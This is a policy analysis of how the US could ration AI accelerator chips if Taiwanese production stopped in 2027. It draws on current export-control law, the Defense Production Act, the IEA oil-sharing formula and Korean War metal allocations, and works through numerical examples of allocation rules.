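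The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has growing influence over what chip factories make. A January 2025 rule requires chip plants and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centres unless they can show otherwise. In November, BIS gave chip designers in countries that need licences fewer ways to overcome that presumption. BIS officials say this gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in other countries.

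Countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. Washington can therefore put pressure on a government without a cap. The rule may still change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

The only remaining country-level limit is the 50% limit on shipments to China and Macau. China, the country the US government trusts least with AI chips, is therefore the only one with a published formula for how many it may buy.

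| Buyer or use | Licence needed? | Numerical limit | What Washington can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company in Germany, Japan or Poland | No | None | Add the country to the licence list |
| American company in one of the five countries | No, if the seller files reports | None | Amend or end the exemption |
| Other company in one of the five countries | Yes | No country cap | Attach a quantity or other conditions to each licence |
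| Saudi company | Yes | No country cap; up to 35,000 GB300s authorised for Humain in November 2025 | Grant more, or stop granting licences |
| UAE government and approved companies | No; status of G42 and Core42 due to end on 6 April 2027 | None announced | Add or remove approved companies |
| Other buyer in the UAE | Yes under the July 2026 rule; unclear since November | No country cap | Approve the buyer, or clarify the requirement |
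| Company from China, Macau or another barred country, wherever it operates | Yes | For chips under the January 2026 policy, shipments to China and Macau of up to 50% of US shipments | Change the percentage or the review policy |
| Foreign data centre renting chips to companies from barred countries | Yes, above the threshold | 12 million TPP before a licence is needed | Change the threshold or extend the rule to other customers |

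## Turning ceilings into rations when new supply collapses

Suppose most chip production in Taiwan stops in January 2027, because of an earthquake, a blockade or a war, and does not resume for at least a year. Nothing like this has happened, so any figure for the remaining supply is a rough estimate, and any account of what officials would do is inferred from existing law and precedent.

A year may be optimistic. Kumar describes US contingency plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers, and an article in a US Army journal that called for bombing the plants if China invaded. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, can reportedly switch the machines off remotely, so the plants could survive an invasion and still produce nothing.

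### Why the old caps would not help

The basic caps of 2025 allowed about 50,000 H100s for each of some 150 middle-tier countries, or 7.5 million in all. That is probably more than plants outside Taiwan could make in the first year, even before the uncapped first tier bought anything. A cap might still limit a very rich buyer, such as the UAE, but the chips it gave up would go to the next-highest bidder, who might well be in the United States, rather than to a country that had received none.

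Sellers would decide who got the chips, as they do now. TSMC divides its capacity among chip designers, the designers divide finished chips among server makers and cloud companies, and the cloud companies divide computing time among their customers. Chen reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's scarcest capacity in September 2026, and that Amazon's chip unit had recently gained more of it. Google and Amazon also design chips largely for their own data centres, so many of those chips are never sold.

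Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, a seller that unexpectedly loses part of its capacity can divide what is left among its customers in any way that is "fair and reasonable". Unless its contracts specify otherwise, Nvidia could give every customer 5% of its order, so a Polish university that had ordered 1,000 chips would get 50. The code also excuses a seller that fails to deliver because it is complying with a government regulation. A rationing order would therefore give Nvidia a good defence against customers whose chips went elsewhere.

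### What would be left to divide

Packaging would probably set the limit. TSMC will be able to package an estimated 130,000 wafers a month with its CoWoS method by the end of 2026, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese news report. A wafer holds roughly 10 to 15 of the largest accelerators, so that is about 16 to 23 million accelerators a year. If each matched a Google TPUv7, they would equal 36 to 54 million H100s.

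Almost all of this capacity is in Taiwan, where TSMC has packaging plants at six sites, according to Zhao's *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. TSMC and the American packaging company Amkor plan two plants in Arizona, but by July 2026 they had only applied for a permit for the first. TSMC has since raised its total US commitment to $265 billion, as James reported in *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (2026), but most of that money will pay for plants that open too late to help in 2027.

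Some packaging would continue outside Taiwan. Amkor already takes overflow work from TSMC, and Intel is offering its own method, EMIB-T, for custom chips from customers such as Google and Amazon. Samsung packages chips in South Korea. These companies could expand, but packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*), so lines ordered in January would add little before the autumn. In the first year, all sites outside Taiwan could plausibly package 2% to 10% of TSMC's normal output, or 0.7 to 5.4 million H100s. The range is wide because the companies publish little about how much AI packaging they do at each site.

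Logic chips would be easier to find. TSMC originally planned its first Arizona plant for 20,000 wafers a month. If each wafer provides enough good silicon for about 20 accelerators like Nvidia's GB300, the plant could supply nearly 5 million a year by making nothing else. But Chen describes it as a 4-nanometre plant, and many of the newest accelerators need a 3-nanometre process, so their designers would have to go back to older chips. Samsung and Intel also make advanced logic chips, but moving a design from TSMC's process to theirs usually takes more than a year. At first they would mostly be limited to chips already designed for their plants.

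Memory, the main bottleneck of 2026, might become fairly plentiful, because South Korea's plants could keep making it while packaging companies could use much less of it. The newest generation is an exception, because SK Hynix relies on TSMC for the bottom layer of each stack. South Korea's bargaining power would at first come more from its packaging and logic plants than from its memory. Memory would matter again once packaging recovered, especially if memory makers had switched their lines to ordinary memory.

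Finished accelerators would also be in warehouses, on aircraft and in half-built servers. If this stock equaled two to eight weeks of normal output, it would come to 1.4 to 8.3 million H100s. But nearly all would already have buyers, and some would be stuck in Taiwan.

The chips already running in data centres would far outnumber the new ones. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that there were at least 15 million H100s, and at that year's rate of production the total had probably doubled or tripled by December. But some of these chips would fail each year. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips and memory interrupted the work about 200 times in 54 days. That is equivalent to about 8% of the chips failing each year, though Meta could presumably put some of them back to work.

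| Source of computing power | Assumption | Millions of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Normal year's production, for comparison | 130,000 packaged wafers a month | 36 to 54 |
| First-year production outside Taiwan | 2% to 10% of normal | 0.7 to 5.4 |
| Finished stock | 2 to 8 weeks of normal production | 1.4 to 8.3 |
| Installed base, December 2026 | Two to three times the January estimate | 30 to 45 |
| Installed chips lost in a year | 3% to 9% fail for good | 0.9 to 4 |

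New production and finished stock together would total 6% to 25% of a normal year's supply. Production alone might do little more than replace failed chips. A country with many data centres could therefore end the year with roughly the computing power it started with, while one that had planned to build its first large site in 2027 would have almost none.

### Bringing back licences

BIS cannot ration exports that need no licence. An ordinary company in Germany, Japan or Poland can currently buy accelerators without one, so BIS would first have to extend the licence requirement to every country. It would also have to suspend the exemptions for American companies in the five listed countries and for approved companies in the UAE. It should keep the manufacturing exception, or licensing could delay silicon from Arizona on its way to a packaging plant in South Korea.

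In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave companies 120 days (17 weeks) to comply with most of the diffusion rule. At normal rates of sale, the largest stock in the table would last less than half that long. If a rationing rule came with the same delay, sellers could ship everything they had before it took effect.

BIS moved much faster in November 2026. It announced its rule on the 15th, filed the text for public inspection on the 16th and put it into force on publication on the 19th. Morrison Foerster notes that certain shipments already in transit had another 30 days. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 let BIS skip the usual notice and waiting period, and would presumably let it do so again in an emergency. But even four days' warning would give a seller time to load a lot of chips onto aircraft.

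### Scarcity as a reason to refuse a licence

It is less clear that BIS could refuse a licence to a German hospital simply because chips were scarce. The Export Administration Act of 1979 allowed export controls for national security, for foreign policy and to protect the domestic economy from an "excessive drain of scarce materials". Congress kept the first two purposes in the 2018 act's statement of policy but dropped the third. BIS still has short-supply controls on a few goods, such as unprocessed western red cedar, but not on chips.

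The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has nevertheless accounted for scarcity in its controls on chips for China. Under the January 2026 rule, the exporter must show that a sale will not delay "any existing or new orders" from customers in the United States. BIS justified this requirement by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. It could make the same argument about sales to Germany, but less convincingly, since it has long treated Germany as a trusted destination. Its case would be stronger if it said that the ration protected allied defence and essential services, which are more obviously matters of security and foreign policy.

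The 2018 act also requires BIS to refuse exports that would do significant harm to the US defence industrial base. Such harm includes making an American-made item less available to federal agencies that need it for national security. The provision could cover a chip made in Arizona but would be hard to apply to one made in South Korea.

A company that lost its chips would have trouble getting a court to intervene, because the act also exempts BIS's decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review. BIS could therefore probably impose a ration under existing export law if it gave security reasons. Congress may not have meant the law to work this way, and it could step in.

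### What the Defense Production Act adds

BIS can use export licences to block a sale but not to require one. The Defense Production Act of 1950 provides some of the power to require sales. Under Title I, the president can require companies to accept certain orders and fill them ahead of others, and can allocate materials and facilities. BIS already runs the priority order system for industrial goods, so it could both license an export to Poland and direct an American seller to deliver it.

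The act is for national defence, which Congress defined to include protecting critical infrastructure and giving foreign countries military or infrastructure assistance. An order of chips for a Polish power grid could therefore qualify. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without significantly disrupting that market. After the loss of Taiwan's plants, that would not be hard to show for accelerators.

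The government used the act to hold back exports in April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency stopped shipments of certain masks and gloves abroad until it had decided whether to keep them for American use. It soon exempted shipments to Canada and Mexico. This is a useful precedent for controlling scarce goods quickly and exempting some countries, but the agency was mainly trying to keep supplies at home and had no plan for dividing them among allies.

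A more immediate problem is that most of the act expires regularly. Congress extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A bill described in the same agency's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would add five years. On 8 October President Trump announced plans to spend up to $150 million under Title III of the act, according to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). This suggests that at least part of the act was still usable, but Title III covers funding, so the announcement does not show whether the Title I powers were in force.

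If those powers had lapsed, federal agencies could not issue new priority contracts. They could arguably still place priority orders under existing contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. That might help the Pentagon but would do little for a foreign hospital without such a contract. Officials planning for a shortage would do well to get Title I renewed beforehand.

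The act also does not allow price controls unless Congress separately authorises them. A country could therefore have a ration of 2,000 chips and a seller under orders to supply them, but still be unable to afford them.

### What US law cannot reach

Washington could use the Defense Production Act to direct Nvidia, Amkor's American operations and TSMC's Arizona subsidiary, but not to order Samsung to package chips in South Korea for a customer in Poland. The foreign direct product rule would let BIS block many of Samsung's sales, but blocking a sale would not supply the chips to another buyer.

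Chips already installed would be even harder to divide. If a German company keeps its accelerators and continues to use them in the same way, there is no export or transfer for BIS to license. BIS could restrict moving or reselling them, but that would tend to keep the chips where they were. Polish users would get access only if the company agreed to share the chips or Germany used its own law to require it.

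| Step | Main US power | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop exports temporarily | BIS rule under the 2018 act | Sellers ship before it takes effect |
| Find the finished stock | Defense Production Act surveys | Foreign owners may not answer |
| Allow each country its share | Export licences | The seller may not deliver |
| Order delivery | Title I of the Defense Production Act | The order does not bind foreign plants |
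| Share chips already in use abroad | None that is likely to be enough | The host government may refuse |

### Whether American buyers would come first

In 2025, Congress considered the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting. It would have changed the 2018 export law to require a "Certification of Priority" from exporters, according to Baker Botts' *"America First" for AI Chips*. Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?* gives the threshold for covered chips as 4,800 TPP, low enough to include Nvidia's A100 from 2020.

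The first version of the GAIN AI Act put American customers ahead of all foreign ones, including allies. Supporters quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* argued that because chips were in short supply, every advanced chip sold abroad was one the United States could not use. The version the Senate passed in October appears to have been narrower. In *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, a statement from a group that backed the bill, MacKenzie describes that version as giving Americans priority over "countries of concern".

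The Senate's 77 to 20 vote is weak evidence of support for the proposal because senators were voting on the whole annual defence bill. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that the proposal was in a package of amendments considered uncontroversial. But the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, urged Republicans to drop it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), and the administration was concerned that it would undermine American sales abroad. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that it would also restrict older chips that posed no security threat.

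The House had no matching provision, and in December lawmakers left the proposal out of the final bill. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* calls this a major win for Nvidia. But in January 2026 BIS included a similar priority for American customers in its rule on sales to China. Officials thus accepted the principle for sales to a rival while opposing a law that would have limited their discretion.

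In a severe shortage, the same condition would work as an export ban if BIS applied it to everyone. Suppose plants can make 1 million accelerators a year, and American customers have 5 million on order. Any chip sent abroad would delay an American order, so foreign buyers would get none for five years unless production recovered. The January wording also counts new orders, so American companies could stay ahead of foreign buyers in the queue by ordering more. The condition covers only chips for use in the United States, so an American cloud company's data centre in Warsaw would wait along with Polish companies' data centres.

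The case for putting Americans first would still be stronger than it was in 2025. Voters would expect their government to look after hospitals and the armed forces at home, and American companies designed most of the chips. But putting Americans first would give South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan less reason to supply the packaging and equipment needed to end the shortage. A limited American priority, for a fixed number of chips or for certain uses, would be easier to combine with a ration for allies.

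### Ranking uses before countries

Officials could rank orders partly by what the chips are for. The existing priority system offers a model, because it ranks orders by the programme they serve. Orders rated DX come before those rated DO, and both come before unrated orders. A ranking for accelerators might be:

1. Replacements for systems that hospitals, power grids or air traffic control depend on.
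2. Defence and intelligence work that cannot use other chips.
3. Work needed to restart chip production, such as designing chips for Samsung's or Intel's plants.
4. Ordinary commercial use, including the training of new models.

The first three groups might not need many chips. If 30 partner countries, including the United States, each needed 5,000 H100s for these groups, the total would be 150,000, or between 3% and 21% of estimated first-year production outside Taiwan. Governments could probably agree on much of this list before settling how to divide the remaining chips, which would be most of the supply.

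The main difficulty is that the same chip can do any of this work. A cloud company might apply for 10,000 chips because a hospital is one of its customers, even if the hospital uses only 200. BIS could prioritize only the capacity the hospital had reserved, and check later how the company was using the chips.

AI companies would also argue that training the most advanced models belongs in the second group. They would have a case, since armed forces use these models and the United States treats leadership in AI as a security interest. But most leading developers are American, and one developer alone could use all the new chips. If officials accepted the argument without a limit, ranking by use would have nearly the same result as putting American buyers first.

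### Early failures

Buyers would start hoarding before BIS published anything. They would see the news from Taiwan as soon as officials did, and many would order far more chips than they needed in the hope of getting a fraction of them. If BIS then based rations on outstanding orders, it would reward the buyers who had exaggerated most. It could instead use orders from before the emergency, but that would favour companies that were already large customers. BIS could also deduct every delivery made since the plants stopped from the ration of the buyer's country. A country that had rushed in 20,000 chips would then wait longer for its next ones.

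Goods already on their way would need similar treatment. A 30-day exemption is reasonable in normal times, but the low estimate is that the finished stock would last only two weeks. BIS could let the shipments arrive and still count them.

Chips could also be licensed but never delivered. Suppose BIS licenses 2,000 accelerators for Poland, and the seller then accepts a better offer from a customer in Texas. Poland's ration would be recorded as used even though no chips had arrived. Export licences generally last four years, and even the diffusion rule's one-year period would be far too long for officials to wait to find out. They could issue licences for 60 days, require the seller to name a delivery date, and return the unused amount to Poland's ration if the chips did not arrive. If American sellers kept missing those dates, officials would need Title I to make them deliver.

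Spare parts are easy to overlook because most of them are not accelerators, but a server can also stop working because it lacks a power supply, a cooling pump or a network card. In its May guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) let legitimate data-centre operators keep servicing their chips, but in a shortage they would also need a supply of parts.

Replacement accelerators are harder to ration. If BIS kept its older licence exception for repairs during a shortage and did not count replacements against the ration, companies could get extra chips by reporting working ones as broken. If it suspended the exception, a German data centre with 10,000 accelerators and a 5% annual failure rate would lose 500 a year and have to compete with new projects to replace them. BIS could set aside a pool of chips for repairs and require owners to hand in each failed chip before receiving another.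 Repair companies could then salvage usable parts from the returned boards.

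## Choosing each country's share

A government with full legal power over every accelerator would still have to decide how many each country should get. Two useful precedents are the formula that oil-importing countries agreed on in 1974 and the shares of scarce metals that governments worked out during the Korean War.

### The 1974 oil-sharing agreement

After the oil crisis of 1973, a group of industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) and promised to share oil if supplies fell sharply again. The rules are in the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2007), the amended text of the founding treaty. Each member must hold emergency reserves equal to 90 days of its net oil imports (originally 60) and keep a plan ready for cutting consumption. Standby oil production and the ability to switch to other fuels can count toward the reserve.

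What members have to do depends on the size of the loss:

| Loss, as a share of normal consumption | What members must do |
|---|---|
| The group loses at least 7% | Each cuts its consumption by 7%, and they share the available oil |
| The group loses at least 12% | Each cuts its consumption by 10%, and they share the available oil |
| One member loses more than 7% | It absorbs the first 7%, and the others make up the rest in proportion to their consumption |

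Normal consumption is the average over a base period of four quarters. The base period leaves out the latest quarter to allow time to collect the data. In an emergency that began in January 2027, it would run from October 2025 to September 2026 and stay fixed until the emergency ended. A country therefore could not get a larger share by buying heavily in the last weeks before the crisis.

Each member is entitled to an amount of oil called its supply right:

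Supply right = permitted consumption − (country's share of the group's required reserves × group shortfall)

The group shortfall is the amount by which the members' total permitted consumption exceeds the oil they have. Take two countries that each normally use 100 barrels a day. Country A imports all its oil, while Country B imports half and produces the rest. A then loses 35 barrels a day of imports, which leaves the pair with 165 barrels instead of 200. The loss is more than 12%, so:

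- Each country must cut its use by 10%, to 90 barrels. Together they may use 180, which is 15 more than they have.
- The missing 15 barrels come out of reserves. A imports twice as much as B, so it has to hold twice the reserve. It draws down 10 barrels and B draws down 5.
- A's supply right is therefore 80 barrels, and B's is 85.
- A has only 65 barrels coming in, so B must supply it with 15.

Each country then uses 90 barrels, including what it takes from reserves. B has the larger supply right only because it has less in storage.

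The treaty has no formal penalties, but according to the IEA's official history, the agency calculates supply rights as if every member had met its obligations. If A had never built up its reserve, it would still be entitled to only 80 barrels and would have nothing to add to them.

The founders also tried to keep politics out of the decision to start sharing. In the 1973 crisis, the industrial countries could not act together without a unanimous political decision. Under the treaty, if the agency's staff find that a loss is large enough, sharing begins within 24 days unless members vote to stop it. Stopping it takes about three-quarters of the members, with at least 60% of the votes, so the United States cannot do it alone.

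### Sweden's request and the move to stock releases

Sweden tested the system in 1979, after the Iranian Revolution had disrupted exports. Its supplies had fallen by more than the treaty's 7% threshold, and in May it asked the other members to start sharing. The members did not give the request enough support to activate the system, and asked the staff to investigate. The staff attributed the shortage to a severe winter, lower Soviet deliveries, price controls and technical problems. Several oil companies said they would consider helping, and the shortage soon eased.

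Sweden had passed the numerical test but received nothing through the formula. A year later the agency's director told members that the system was meant for events such as war, major natural disasters and deliberate export cuts, not for ordinary market forces or short-lived shortages. This distinction was reasonable, but it meant that decisions depended on judgement as well as the percentages.

In 1979, when oil prices roughly doubled, the members also agreed to reduce their demand by 2 million barrels a day, about 5% of their consumption, but did not say how much each country would save. The official history concludes that this omission substantially weakened the agreement, because it was hard to hold any one government responsible.

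In the 1980s the IEA turned to coordinating releases from reserves, putting more oil on the market without deciding who should buy it. By the mid-1990s, members had still never activated the sharing formula. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six collective actions up to March 2026 and describes the release of emergency stocks as the main tool. It also says that each member contributes in proportion to its share of the group's oil consumption.

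The sixth action was by far the largest. After war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, all 32 members agreed on 11 March 2026 to make 400 million barrels available. IEA (2026) called the disruption the largest to supply in the history of the oil market. By the IEA's count, members planned to contribute 426 million barrels, including 172 million from the United States and 80 million from Japan. Canada is a net exporter and does not have to hold reserves, so it offered 24 million barrels of extra production instead.

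AOG Digital's *IEA Unleashes Record 400M Barrel Oil Stockpile Release Amid Iran War Disruptions* quotes Japan's prime minister as saying that the country would "act first" and release oil without formal IEA approval. Other countries took much longer. By mid-October, members had released about 330 million barrels and had about 100 million left to release, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). Some governments may have delayed deliberately to keep oil for later.

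The total number of barrels also did not show that diesel was short. *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) reported that damaged refineries and disrupted tanker traffic had helped push diesel to record prices in many markets, and that members had agreed to give diesel priority. They could still do so because they had large reserves left. *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (Xinhua, 2026) put their public reserves at about 1.1 billion barrels, including more than 200 million of diesel.

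So even in the worst disruption on record, governments chose to add oil to the market and let buyers compete for it. They could do this because they had spent decades filling storage tanks.

### Sharing metals during the Korean War

The Korean War began in June 1950, and by January 1951 raw materials in world trade cost 60% more. That month France, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed what became the International Materials Conference. The Council of Europe's *Work of the Organisation for European Economic cooperation* (1952) describes how the conference worked.

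The conference had seven committees, each for one material or a group of them, such as copper, zinc and lead. Each committee had 11 to 16 members, the main producers and consumers of its materials. Together they accounted for 80% to 90% of production and consumption in the non-communist world. Smaller countries could put their case to a committee without joining it. One of them was Israel, which received 100 tonnes of copper for the second quarter of 1952, according to JTA's *International Materials Conference Allocates Copper for Israel* (1952). The total copper allocation for all countries was about 724,000 tonnes.

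For the scarcest materials, the committees set a share for each country, usually every quarter. They worked roughly like this:

1. Estimate how much of the material would be available.
2. Set aside what countries needed for defence.
3. Take each country's consumption in a base period, adjust it for special circumstances and sometimes add a little for stockpiles.
4. Scale these figures down to fit the remaining supply.

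The copper figures for 1952 show the scaling at work:

| Thousand tonnes of copper | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 366.0 | 355.6 | −2.8% |
| United Kingdom | 100.0 | 97.2 | −2.8% |
| Germany | 51.0 | 49.5 | −2.9% |
| France | 38.0 | 36.9 | −2.9% |
| All countries | 744.6 | 723.6 | −2.8% |

When the copper supply fell, every country lost almost exactly the same percentage of its allocation. The United States received 49% of the total in both quarters.

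Defence was the weak point, because members discussed making countries justify their defence needs but did not agree to it, so the committees accepted each country's figure. That gave governments a reason to classify as many of their needs as possible as defence.

The committees could only make recommendations, but governments seem to have accepted them readily. The conference's own report, as summarised in *International Materials conference* (1954), counts their "prompt acceptance" as part of the conference's major accomplishment. *The International Materials Conference*, a New Zealand account from April 1952, gives the less flattering explanation that the committees could not impose shares, so they had to propose ones that governments would accept anyway.

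A country that accepted its share also had no guarantee of receiving the metal. The Council of Europe report describes most allocations as a "hunting licence", because the buyer still had to find a seller and agree on a price. Some countries could not fill their molybdenum quotas in the third quarter of 1951, and early reports suggested that copper and zinc quotas were also hard to fill. The report dates from May 1952, when copper allocations were only in their third quarter, so it does not show how well members complied over the whole period.

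Sulphur was an exception. Most of it came from the United States, where the Commerce Department's Office of International Trade distributed exports in line with the conference's recommendations. This is probably the closest precedent for what BIS might do with chips, because an international committee worked out the shares and the main supplier's export authority put them into effect.

Producers had bargaining power too. To get Chile's partial agreement, the other members let it sell outside the scheme 20% of the output of its large copper mines and all the output of its small ones. Copper sold free of controls could sell for far more. According to the Senate Finance Committee (1953), the US price ceiling for domestic copper was 24.5 cents a pound, while Chilean copper sold in the United States for 36.5 cents after the US government lifted price controls on foreign copper in June 1952.

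Even with a formula, large members also bargained outside the committees. A State Department record of US–UK talks from the period shows American officials telling the British that they had offered too little to justify the amount of steel they wanted. The two sides also discussed aluminium and copper.

As supplies recovered, the committees ended their allocations one material at a time. By November 1952 they had stopped allocating zinc and newsprint but were still allocating copper, sulphur, tungsten, molybdenum, nickel and cobalt, according to a British minister in Hansard (1952). The conference closed in 1953.

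### Possible rules for chips

The simplest rule would give each country a share of new chips in proportion to what it bought before the shortage. Sellers' invoices would provide most of the figures, and nobody can change old invoices. But the rule favours countries that already have the most chips, and it preserves the effects of earlier US licensing, for example on Saudi purchases. Governments could also disagree about which country a purchase counts towards. If a company in Singapore paid for chips that now run in Malaysia, both countries might claim them.

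Officials could instead set a country's share according to how many chips it already has, known as its installed base. If the aim is to keep existing services running, countries with more chips should get a larger share because they need more replacements, but this gives their companies a reason to exaggerate failures. A large installed base should mean a smaller share if the aim is to help countries with little computing power, which gives companies a reason to hide chips or place them abroad. Officials who used both methods would need to specify which chips each one applied to.

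Population and economic output are harder to manipulate at short notice. If shares were based on population, India would get about four times as many chips as the United States, though it might not have the data centres to run them. Output is a better guide to how many chips a country can use, but it can also mislead. Ireland's output, for instance, includes large profits that foreign companies book there. Under either measure, a country might claim its full share and resell the chips it could not use.

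Ranking requests by use would help the countries whose hospitals, power grids and armed forces depend most on AI. But countries may exaggerate their needs if nobody checks their claims, as the Korean War committees show. One remedy would be to give each country a fixed number of chips for essential uses and let it decide which of its projects should get them. A defence ministry that exaggerated its needs would then take chips from its own country's hospitals rather than from another country.

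Reserving a share for countries that help make chips would favour South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands. But each country's contribution is hard to measure, because a chip made in 2027 may depend on both a Dutch machine delivered in 2022 and Korean memory. A country could also hold back supplies until it got a better share. Rewarding extra production would be simpler, for instance by letting a country keep a fifth of any additional accelerators it packages. This would resemble Chile's exemption but apply only to new output.

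An auction would give the chips to the highest bidders, but a bid reflects the buyer's wealth more closely than the value of the work. The biggest American cloud companies would probably win most of the chips, and they might buy some just to keep them from competitors. A milder version would give each country a share and let it sell what it did not need. If Poland had no room for some of its chips, it could sell them to Germany. But a government short of money might also sell chips that its hospitals needed.

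Tier weights are the rule closest to the 2025 system. Officials would multiply each country's past purchases by a number set by its tier, then divide the chips in proportion to the results. This would reward trust and closeness to Washington. A government could benefit without falsifying a report by lobbying for a better tier, perhaps by offering investment in the United States, as the UAE did.

### A worked example

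The numbers in this example are invented. Before the crisis, the United States bought 700,000 accelerators a year, its first-tier allies bought 200,000, and middle-tier partners bought 100,000. All the chips are the same model. Now only 200,000 a year are available.

- Equal cuts: everyone gets 20% of what they bought before.
- US first: American buyers want 700,000, so they take all 200,000.
- Tier weights: purchases by the United States and the first tier count in full, while the middle tier's count at half. The weighted total is 950,000, so the middle tier gets 50,000 ÷ 950,000 of the supply.

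The oil formula needs two more assumptions. Suppose all 200,000 chips come from American plants, which made the same number before the crisis, so that the United States used to import 500,000. Suppose also that everyone was required to hold a reserve of three months' imports. The loss is more than 12%, so the required cut in consumption is 10%. In thousands of chips:

| | United States | First-tier allies | Middle-tier partners | Total |
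|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal purchases | 700 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Permitted after a 10% cut | 630 | 180 | 90 | 900 |
| Normal imports | 500 | 200 | 100 | 800 |
| Share of required reserves | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Share of the 700 shortfall to meet from reserves | 437.5 | 175 | 87.5 | 700 |
| Supply right | 192.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 200 |

The United States would have to give up only 7,500 of the chips it made. If the surviving plants were instead in a first-tier country such as South Korea, the same calculation would give the first tier 180,000 chips and the United States 17,500.

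| Rule | United States | First-tier allies | Middle-tier partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 140,000 (−80%) | 40,000 (−80%) | 20,000 (−80%) |
| US first | 200,000 (−71%) | 0 (−100%) | 0 (−100%) |
| Tier weights | 147,400 (−79%) | 42,100 (−79%) | 10,500 (−89%) |
| Oil formula, plants in the United States | 192,500 (−72.5%) | 5,000 (−97.5%) | 2,500 (−97.5%) |
| Oil formula, plants in a first-tier country | 17,500 (−97.5%) | 180,000 (−10%) | 2,500 (−97.5%) |

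If the United States came first, its partners would lose every chip they would get under equal cuts. American buyers want so many chips that they would still be 71% short.

The middle tier loses the most under tier weights, but other countries gain little. Halving its weight takes away about 9,500 chips. The United States gets 7,400 of them, which raises its total 5% above what it would receive under equal cuts. Even if the middle tier got nothing, the American total would rise only to about 156,000 chips. The effect on a single middle-tier country could be much larger. If Poland had made 5% of the tier's purchases, it would receive 1,000 chips under equal cuts and about 530 under tier weights.

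The oil formula gives such lopsided results because it assumes the reserves exist. Reserves equal to three months of imports would total 200,000 chips for the whole group, but the formula calls for 700,000 from reserves over the year, so they would run out in about 15 weeks. Under the treaty, once members have used half of their required reserves, they must meet and decide what else to do, including whether to cut consumption further. In this example, they would have to meet after about seven weeks.

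Without reserves, the required cut must equal the whole 80% loss. Permitted consumption then equals supply, and each group's supply right is 20% of its normal purchases, so the oil formula cuts every group by the same percentage.

### Why chips are not like oil

Oil is gone once someone burns it, while an accelerator can work for years. A country that receives 80% less oil soon has to use much less, unless it has reserves. A country that receives 80% fewer new chips still has its old ones, so the same cut can do very different amounts of damage. Suppose two countries each planned to buy 20,000 chips this year and receive 4,000, and that 5% of their existing chips fail:

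| | Chips at the start | Expected at the end | Actual at the end | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established country | 100,000 | 115,000 | 99,000 | 14% |
| Late starter | 5,000 | 24,750 | 8,750 | 65% |

Growth also makes a base period less fair. The world's stock of AI computing power is growing so quickly that a country's purchases a year ago may be a poor guide to what it needs now. A country that bought 2,000 chips in the base period and had ordered 20,000 for this year would get only 400 if allocations were cut to 80% below base-period purchases. Under the oil treaty, members were to consider growth when they reviewed the base period, but oil consumption rarely changes this fast.

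The oil treaty converts imported fuels into an equivalent amount of crude, much as TPP converts different chips into one unit. As the diesel shortage of 2026 showed, such a total doesn't show whether a country has the types it needs. A country could receive its full share in TPP but get Google chips when all its software runs on Nvidia's. A rationing plan would probably need separate shares for at least a few broad types of chip.

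A chip can also serve users in another country without moving, so the place that receives it may not be the place that benefits.

The hardest difference to fix is that chips have no public reserve. IEA members had more than 1.2 billion barrels in emergency stocks before the March release, according to AOG Digital. Governments could stockpile accelerators, but chips become outdated quickly. An H100 bought in 2023 has about a quarter of the TPP of a GB300.

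Governments might do better to reserve the use of chips that are already running. A government could pay a cloud company every year for the right to take over, say, 5% of its chips in an emergency, while other customers used them the rest of the time. The oil treaty has a roughly similar rule that lets members count standby production and fuel switching toward their reserves, along with stored oil. Standby packaging lines could also count toward a chip reserve, though keeping them idle would be expensive.

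### What could carry over

Equal cuts from a fixed base period would be the most practical starting point. The copper committees used a very similar method, and the oil formula gives the same result once the reserves are gone. Equal cuts need little data and do not require allies to rank one another. The base period should end at least a quarter before the emergency, as in the oil treaty. Chips should be counted in the country where they were running, not the country of the subsidiary that paid for them.

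Equal cuts would still be hard on countries that had only just begun to buy. The metals conference recognised the value of holding back part of the supply for later adjustments, and a chip plan could include a similar reserve. In the worked example, a reserve of 20,000 chips would leave 126,000 for the United States, 36,000 for the first tier and 18,000 for the middle tier. The reserve could go to late starters, urgent repairs and countries that had lost a data centre. Every government would ask for some of it, so the members would need to agree beforehand on what counted as hardship.

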